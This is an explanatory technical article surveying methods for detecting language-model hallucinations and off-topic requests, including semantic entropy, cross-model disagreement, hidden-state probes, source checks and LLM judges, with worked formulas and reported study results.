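When a model has no good answer to a question, its answer often changes each time the question is asked. Software can therefore ask the question several times at a temperature above 0 and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This catches many arbitrary errors but misses consistent ones, because repeated wrong answers agree with each other just as correct answers do.

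The random draws are used only to measure how the model divides its probability among possible answers, so users don't have to see them. A developer can show the user one answer generated at a low temperature and use ten others, generated at a higher temperature, to decide whether to trust the first.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) describe an early version of the method in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at a temperature of 0. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages on each subject at a temperature of 1, and software compared every sentence of the original with these samples. For example, if most samples contradict the birthplace given in the original, the birthplace is probably invented. The method needs only the generated text, so it also works on services that hide token probabilities.

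Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing passages, and the best was asking a chatbot whether each sample supported the sentence being checked. They scored detectors by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, averaged over all flagging thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. Using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83% to 88%, depending on the formula, and asking the chatbot scored 93%.

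A passage had about eight sentences, so checking each one against 20 samples took about 160 requests. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

A model can give the same answer in different words, so comparing the wording may suggest disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues solve this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*, 2024).

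The software samples ten answers at T = 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. A language model then checks whether pairs of answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other, so they go into the same group. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the other way round, so they go into separate groups.

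Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates it from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A discrete version, which performs about as well, uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital split into six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

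−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would give 0, whether the answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". Six answers of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and one other would give 0.90, and swapping the counts for Canberra and Sydney would give the same result, since the formula depends only on the size of each group and not on which is right.

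### What the Nature study found

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths problems, with 400 test questions from each set. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these questions, because the models made too few errors with them. They took an answer sampled at T = 0.1 as the model's best and checked how well each detector predicted that it was wrong:

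| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own estimate that its answer is true, after seeing the alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Variation in wording as well as meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | The network's internal state, read by a trained classifier | 0.687 |

The researchers also tested semantic entropy on 21 biographies written by GPT-4. Resampling whole sentences doesn't work well here, because one sample may cover a person's family and the next their career. Instead, the software turned each of 150 factual claims into questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

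Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. The researchers exclude systematic reasoning failures and errors learned from bad training data, and say their method can't guarantee factual accuracy.

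The AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless covers errors of every kind, so arbitrary errors were probably common in these models. Newer models may make fewer of them, since Huang and colleagues found that post-training lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.51.

### Choosing the sampling temperature

The temperature has to be high enough to reveal uncertainty but low enough to keep known answers stable. Take the two models of Australia's capital again: model A, which gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, and model B, which gives Sydney 0.55 and Canberra 0.40. With unlimited samples, their semantic entropies would be:

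| | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, usually right | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Model B, usually wrong | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

A detector works only if model B scores clearly higher than model A. At T = 0.1 both models nearly always repeat their top answer, and at T = 2 both vary so much that their scores are almost the same. The best temperature in this example is between these, but it would be different for other probabilities.

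The best temperature also differs between experiments. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports that semantic entropy's score on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.55 at T = 0.3 to 0.70 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 1.4. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, which also favours higher temperatures. But in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a related signal from repeated sampling worked best at T = 0.3 and worst at T = 1, with no steady trend between them.

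*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, September 2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more varied answers but did not consistently improve detection. For detectors that combine token probabilities with meaning, the average AUROC on ambiguous questions was highest at T = 0.5 (0.70) and fell to 0.46 at T = 1.2. On questions that require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.71 at T = 1.2.

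A developer with labelled examples can fit the temperature to the model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a fitted temperature worked better than fixed values of 0.5 and 1. Without such examples, a temperature of 1 is a reasonable default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

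### Combining meaning with token probabilities

Pawar and colleagues compared 13 detectors on seven sets of questions and four models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks included reading handwritten cheques and summarizing invented financial reports. Depending on the task, for 39% to 99% of the questions where a model hallucinated, all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy 0.

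Token probabilities can still show uncertainty when the meaning doesn't change, so the researchers combined the two signals in several ways:

- TopK adds up the uncertainty among the likeliest tokens at each step and the variation in confidence between samples.
- CoCoA multiplies an answer's token uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples.
- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are several meaning groups, and a classifier trained on token probabilities if there is only one.
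- Stacked is a classifier trained on both signals for every question.

Gated and Stacked need labelled examples of right and wrong answers from the task. These are some of the AUROCs for GPT-5.4:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Ungrouped version | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
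| Combining facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and task, and its best version was within 0.05 of the leader in 20. It is a sensible first choice for a developer with labelled data, but its lead is uncertain. No task had more than 200 questions, and on every task the leading detector's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other detector. Stacked also had more chances to lead, because the comparison included three versions of it and only one of TopK.

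The 99% figure for the financial summaries probably overstates how often the models repeated themselves. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. The ungrouped version of semantic entropy, which uses the similarities directly, did far better on GPT-5.4's summaries and cheques, so the samples must have contained useful differences that the grouping discarded.

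Some errors showed up in neither signal. Among questions where the model hallucinated but all its answers fell into a single meaning group, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical correctly answered question with a single group.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. One of the ambiguous questions asks how many members a criminal jury has, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

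### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

In Tan and colleagues' tests on four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little and so score higher on semantic entropy than a repeated error.

Part of the problem may come from training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) suggests that models learn to repeat answers they invented earlier in training. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to vary their answers, which is meant to give semantic entropy more variation to measure. This could help if a model is unsure but always gives the same guess. It seems less likely to help if the model learned a fact wrongly. Only someone who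 can retrain the model can use this method.

Errors in long answers can also be hard to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on invented claims by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Claims that directly followed another invented claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than those that started a run, and were nearly four times as numerous. A likely reason for the lower entropy is that the text already contains the false premise, so the next false claim follows naturally from it.

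### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score:

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of a set of models

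Suppose a model answers "Sydney" every time, and similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different cities. Its disagreement with itself is 0. If three of four other models answer "Canberra" and one answers "Sydney", the average similarity is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75. If all four answer "Sydney", the total uncertainty is 0 and the method misses the error.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model to keep the number of samples equal. Using several models raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require combining facts. On short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement between models was least informative for news summaries, because an article can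 have several different good summaries.

Other studies found much more overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple choice makes such agreement more likely because there are few wrong options. Tan and colleagues asked open-ended questions and counted an overlap only if the second model also repeated the error every time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they are more accurate or come from the same company.

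Many developers therefore pair models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time (4% + 0.36 × 16%). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces the rate to 6.3%.

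Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal states as they judged true and false claims. With one reading method, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The second model's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

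### Rephrasing the question

Rewording a question can reveal an error that resampling misses. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models more likely to get it wrong. They found such failures in several model families. The result supports using rephrasing to test how stable a model's answer is, but it also implies that rephrasing will sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct answer.

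*Inv-Entropy* also describes a detector based on paraphrased questions, which scored between 0.75 and 0.80 at each of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.4. Its advantage over semantic entropy was largest at 0.3, where resampling produced little variation. *BEACON* (2026) combined stability under paraphrasing with semantic entropy and other signals, and reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. Some of that gain may come from training the combined detector on labelled examples.

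Another method, which Gorbett and colleagues used, is to test the model on the opposite claim too. If the model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, one of those answers must be wrong, and software can detect the contradiction without doing any arithmetic. But this method misses the error if the model labels only the false claim as true.

### Cost and cheaper versions

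Generating ten samples as well as the answer shown to the user takes about eleven times as much generation as the answer alone. Semantic entropy also needs entailment checks to group the answers by meaning. The software compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning need 9 comparisons, and ten with different meanings need 45. Each comparison can require two checks, one for whether the first answer entails the second and one for the reverse.

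Most methods use 5 or 10 samples, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and got the best average result with 10. Ten samples will still miss a meaning that has a 5% probability about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a correction for missed meanings. Pawar and colleagues tested two such corrections on GPT-5.4, and the corrections changed the AUROC by about 0.01 or less on six of the seven tasks.

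Counting words takes much less computation than checking entailment. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that flags words that are rare across the samples, after allowing for near-synonyms. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested small models that can run on a phone or laptop. On Llama 3.2 3B, a word-overlap score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, with 0.89 against 0.87. These rankings are unreliable because the models answered only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions correctly, but the results give little reason to run entailment checks when answers are only a few words long.

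The word-overlap score requires several samples. Another detector in the same test needs only one answer, because it measures the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. It scored 0.72 on Llama and 0.89 on Qwen. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state also avoid the extra samples.

### When the temperature is fixed

Developers can still resample a model whose temperature they can't change, as long as the fixed value is above 0. The default for OpenAI's and Google's models is usually 1, which Farquhar and colleagues also used. But each sample from a reasoning model includes its reasoning, which makes ten samples expensive. The strongest models' answers may also vary too little for the method to detect many invented ones. In Kelly and colleagues' tests on easy questions, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from extra attempts.

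If a system always uses greedy decoding, resampling reveals almost nothing, and semantic entropy will be close to 0 for every question. Rephrasing the question or asking another model can still produce disagreement. Token probabilities may also help, if the service returns them. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that services typically calculate them from the original logits, as if T were 1, whatever the sampling temperature. They can therefore show how close the alternatives were even when decoding is greedy.

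Agreement alone is not enough reason to trust an answer to a hard question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems, with 50 samples for each case. In one set of results on the science questions, a model's agreement with itself reached 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

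## Detecting invented content from internal states and source documents

Some detectors need only one answer from the model. A probe looks for signs of invention in the model's internal states, while a source check compares the answer with a document. Probes are fast and catch many invented names and dates, but they do poorly when the model bases a wrong answer on something it has learned well. A source check can catch those errors if the document is correct and covers the point.

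### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has about 4,000 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that turns one of these lists into a probability that the text is wrong. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 1, and b is −1. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%.

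Training changes only w and b, so the language model stays the same. Training requires labelled examples, which are simplest to get by asking the model questions with known answers and marking each reply right or wrong.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes without an answer key. They had a model answer each question once and saved the hidden state. Then they sampled ten more answers at T = 1, labelled the question "high" or "low" according to its semantic entropy, and trained a probe to predict that label from the saved state. The probe could thus estimate from one answer how much ten would disagree. It did almost as well using the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On unfamiliar sets of questions, these probes detected errors better than probes trained on right and wrong answers, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. They didn't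 perform as well as semantic entropy itself, and they probably share its weakness at detecting errors the model makes consistently.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

A single score for a whole answer helps little when a page contains 40 correct details and two invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token. They collected detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and academic references. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, picked out names, dates and citations and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as invented. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them, so the labels used for training and testing contain a fair number of mistakes.

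All the tokens in a phrase get the same label, even though only the final digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Training therefore begins by comparing every token's score with the label, then gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score in each phrase. The finished detector also gives each phrase its highest token score, so an invented citation whose tokens score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.72 gets 0.72.

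These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of trainable weights to the model's layers, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty for such changes kept the output close to the original, and detection reached an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers.

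The medical and maths results are the most encouraging because the training data included neither set. The advantage over simpler methods was less consistent on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct details, the LoRA probe flagged 72% of the invented ones in the 70B model's long factual answers. If 10 of 100 details were invented, it would flag about 7 of them, along with 9 correct ones.

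Software can also stop an answer as soon as one token's score passes a threshold, and output "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this too large a loss for practical use.

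### Truth, familiarity or uncertainty

A false statement may contain only real names. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, where he lived for years. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes have trouble detecting such errors because hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

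To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked information about the subject from reaching the point where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. On Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this kind. They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers:

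| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, but using them detected unassociated errors nearly as well as using the probe did. Much of the probe's success may come from distinguishing obscure subjects from famous ones. This is a problem for ordinary users, who probably ask about famous subjects more often. Associated errors were more common for those subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

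Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. The probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is above chance, and Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on maths problems, where the fame of the subject can hardly matter.

Probes can also detect doubt that the model doesn't express. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examined wrong answers that a model had endorsed when checking its own work. The model later changed 26.8% of them anyway, and a probe predicted which answers it would change with an AUROC of 0.87. But a probe that detects an error can't always predict its effect on the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), five models reasoned from text that contained planted errors. A probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score didn't predict whether they would affect the final answer.

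### Is there an early warning of confident errors?

Huang and colleagues found that post-training makes confident errors more common, and reported that these errors give "no early warning signal" inside the network. They converted the hidden state at each layer into next-word probabilities, as DoLa does, and compared right and wrong answers that ended with at least 95% confidence. The two groups looked much alike at every stage, and in both the model settled on its final word only in about the last 15% of layers.

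This method shows only which word each layer favours, but a hidden state can contain other information. The same researchers trained linear probes on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong. For three versions of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the probes' AUROC was about 0.73 at layer 8 and between 0.80 and 0.82 at layer 31. The probes could therefore partly distinguish wrong answers from right ones a quarter of the way through the network, before the model had settled on a word.

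These probes may also partly detect how obscure a subject is, because the researchers don't report matching the right and wrong answers by how well known their subjects were. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that right answers, inventions and refusals were mixed together at layer 14. By layer 28, the refusals had formed a distinct cluster, and a small group of confident inventions had separated too. This fits the idea that the signal gets stronger in later layers.

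### New subjects, new models and misleading tests

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether hallucination detectors trained on one subject work on others. The detectors relied on a small set of neurons, and the tests covered five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on other subjects.

Some of that drop may come from including tasks such as judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is a misjudgement rather than an invented fact. Probes seem to transfer better between sets of factual questions. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the questions they were tested on.

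Obeso and colleagues found that the length of the training answers also matters. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on short ones, while probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones, even with more training data. Building a good detector for long text therefore takes more work, because long answers are much harder to label.

Their probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. This is hard to explain if a probe detects only the writer's uncertainty, because the probed model did not write the text. A developer could therefore use an open model to check text from a hosted one. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it includes true facts that a small model has not learned. They could do much worse on text from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable than any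 of the five models tested.

High scores can also result from how researchers build a test. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, got an average AUROC of 0.95 from a simple linear probe, which matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. But their examples were ready-made pairs of right and wrong replies that the models hadn't written. The pattern that separated right from wrong also differed between datasets, so a probe trained on one might not work on another.

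In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors and found a serious flaw in four of their six datasets: the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. On HaluEval, one of the four, a program that only compared the wording of the answers scored 0.98 without any access to the model. On HaluBench, where models answered freely, two probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.91. Detectors trained without such labels, including semantic entropy probes, performed close to chance.

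All 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents. The test set had only about 100 answers, too few to distinguish a weak detector from a useless one. Several detectors also average the hidden states over the whole answer, which could hide a single invented detail. Even so, the result gives little reason to rely on probes of this kind to tell whether an answer matches its document.

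### Splitting an answer into claims

A source check compares the answer directly with source documents. The software first splits the answer into claims that each make sense alone. For example, "The Bank of Canada opened in 1935, and it sets the country's policy rate" becomes "The Bank of Canada opened in 1935" and "The Bank of Canada sets Canada's policy rate". The software replaces "it" with the bank's name because nobody could check the second claim otherwise.

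An entailment model can then test each claim against the source document. This classifier takes two texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Semantic entropy requires entailment in both directions, but a source check only requires the document to entail the claim, since the document usually contains much more than the claim does.

If the document is long, the software first has to find the relevant passages. It can wrongly flag a claim if it picks the wrong passage, or if the support is spread over two passages and it checks the claim against each one separately.

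The last step is to mark the unsupported words in the original answer. This can be awkward because splitting the answer rewrites its text, so Obeso and colleagues labelled names and dates in place. A span detector trained on answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages also avoids the rewriting. It processes the document and the answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, much as Obeso and colleagues' probes score each one.

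### When a false claim passes

Suppose a bank's AI assistant has a document from March that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% but doesn't say where the Bank of Canada is based. In July, the rate rises to 5.00%. In August, a customer asks about the Bank of Canada, and the assistant replies, "The Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25%. Its headquarters are in Ottawa."

| Claim | Does the document support it? | Is it true in August? | Result |
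|---|---|---|---|
| The policy rate is 4.25% | Yes | No | Passes |
| The headquarters are in Ottawa | No | Yes | Flagged |

Both results are correct if the check is meant to show whether the answer follows the document, but they mislead users who take "passed" to mean true and "flagged" to mean false. A label such as "not found in the document" would be clearer.

A newer source would fix the first problem. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a version of this check in which software retrieves the central bank's latest figure, 5.00%, and flags the answer of 4.25% because the two conflict.

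### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can split the output into claims and test each one. For each test, its prompt contains the document, the claim, and the question of whether the document supports the claim. The model can combine evidence from several passages and explain its decision. Manakul and colleagues' best detector worked similarly, using repeated samples in place of the document.

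Judges tend to favour longer answers, and some favour text written by their own model family. A judge may also rely on facts learned in training when it checks a claim against a source. It might accept the claim about Ottawa because the claim is true, even though the document doesn't mention it. A prompt that tells the judge to use only the document should help, but the judge may not always follow it.

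The choice of judge can reverse a result, as it did when Sun had a model revise its own answers. HaluBench's labels come from an automated judge, so a probe that scores high on it may partly have learned to predict that judge's mistakes.

Obeso and colleagues measured how often their labelling model was wrong by inserting known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 10 of 100 details were wrong, it would flag about 8 of them and 14 correct ones. The model is more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a developer should run a similar test before trusting any model as a judge. Roig's made-up documents make it possible to compare models without a judge, but checking live answers still requires one.

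### Access, delay and cost

| Method | What it needs | When it can flag an error | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states | As each token appears | Almost none |
| Probe with LoRA | Hidden states and the ability to modify the model | As each token appears | Small |
| Entailment model | The answer and a document | After each complete claim | Splitting, plus one small-model run per claim and passage |
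| Span detector | The answer and a document | Usually after the full answer | One run of a trained model |
| Language model as judge | The answer and a document | After each complete claim | One or more calls to a large model |
| Judge with web search | The answer | After each complete claim | Several searches and model calls per claim |

Probes add little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's timings, a standard probe added 0.11 seconds per answer and a more elaborate one 1.2 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT ran the model ten more times. Labelling the training examples takes the most work. Obeso and colleagues published their labelled examples, and a probe for one model did about as well when trained on another model's labelled answers as on its own.

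Source checks take more work as answers get longer. Checking 30 claims against five relevant passages takes 150 entailment checks. With web search, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. But these methods need only the text, so they work with any hosted model. Customers of hosted models usually can't read the hidden states, so they can use a probe only by running the text through an open model.

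A developer with access to hidden states could run a probe on every detail and send only the flagged ones to a slower source check. If 10 details in 100 were invented, then at the LoRA probe's rates the source check would cover about 16 details instead of 100, but the probe would miss about three of the 10 invented ones. The missed errors would probably include many that come from strong associations, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama. For medical or legal answers, checking every claim is probably worth the extra time.

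## Detecting requests and answers outside the intended subject

A scope check decides whether a request or an answer falls within the subject a system is meant to handle. Small trained classifiers can correctly classify about 99% of test requests written by a language model, but one caught only about half of the off-topic requests from real users of a JPMorgan chatbot. Off-topic requests are often rare, so even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct flags.

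### Why a narrow system needs a check

Developers test a system on the subject they built it for, so they know much less about how it behaves on other subjects. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and gave it articles from CNN. It often produced the useless summary "All images are copyrighted".

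When an assistant answers from documents, the software looks for the passages closest to the request and usually finds some even if none is relevant. The model may then write a fluent answer that the passages don't support, as Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. For example, if a customer asks a bank's assistant how to appeal a parking fine, the search might return a page about disputed card payments, and the model might describe that procedure as if it applied to parking fines.

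A request can also be on topic but not allowed, such as a question about a neighbour's bank balance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat the two issues separately:

| | Policy allows an answer | Policy forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The documents cover the request | Answer | Refuse |
| The documents don't cover it | Abstain or redirect | Abstain, and perhaps flag it |

A scope check helps to choose the row, while choosing the column takes a separate policy filter.

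### Leaving the decision to the model

The simplest check is a system prompt that describes the subject and tells the model to refuse everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote such prompts for 21 assistants. They gave each assistant 50 in-scope questions, along with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
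|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The best models did well at both tasks, and newer ones may do better. But multiple-choice exam questions are unusually easy to recognize as off topic, so refusal rates could be lower for ordinary off-topic requests.

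Lei and colleagues also tried following each request with a reminder to focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 98.4% of the off-topic questions, up from 69.7%, and accepted almost as many in-scope ones as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder raised the refusal rate for off-topic questions from 98.9% to 100% but cut the acceptance rate for in-scope ones from 96.7% to 56.6%. A developer who adds a reminder should therefore measure both rates.

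Another option is to train the model itself to refuse irrelevant requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning works best when the examples of irrelevant requests are diverse.

### Checking the request and checking the answer

A separate detector can examine the request, the answer or both. A request check runs first, so it can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it can't predict what the model will write. An answer check can catch a reply that starts with mortgages and ends with gardening tips.

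An answer check also has to consider the question. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year." That is a reasonable answer if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but bad advice if they asked how often to shower.

### Similarity to in-scope examples

To check a request, software can represent its meaning as an embedding, a, and compare this with the embedding of an in-scope example, b, using cosine similarity:

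similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the example's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a request at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 and one at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. The software flags a request whose similarity to the nearest examples is too low.

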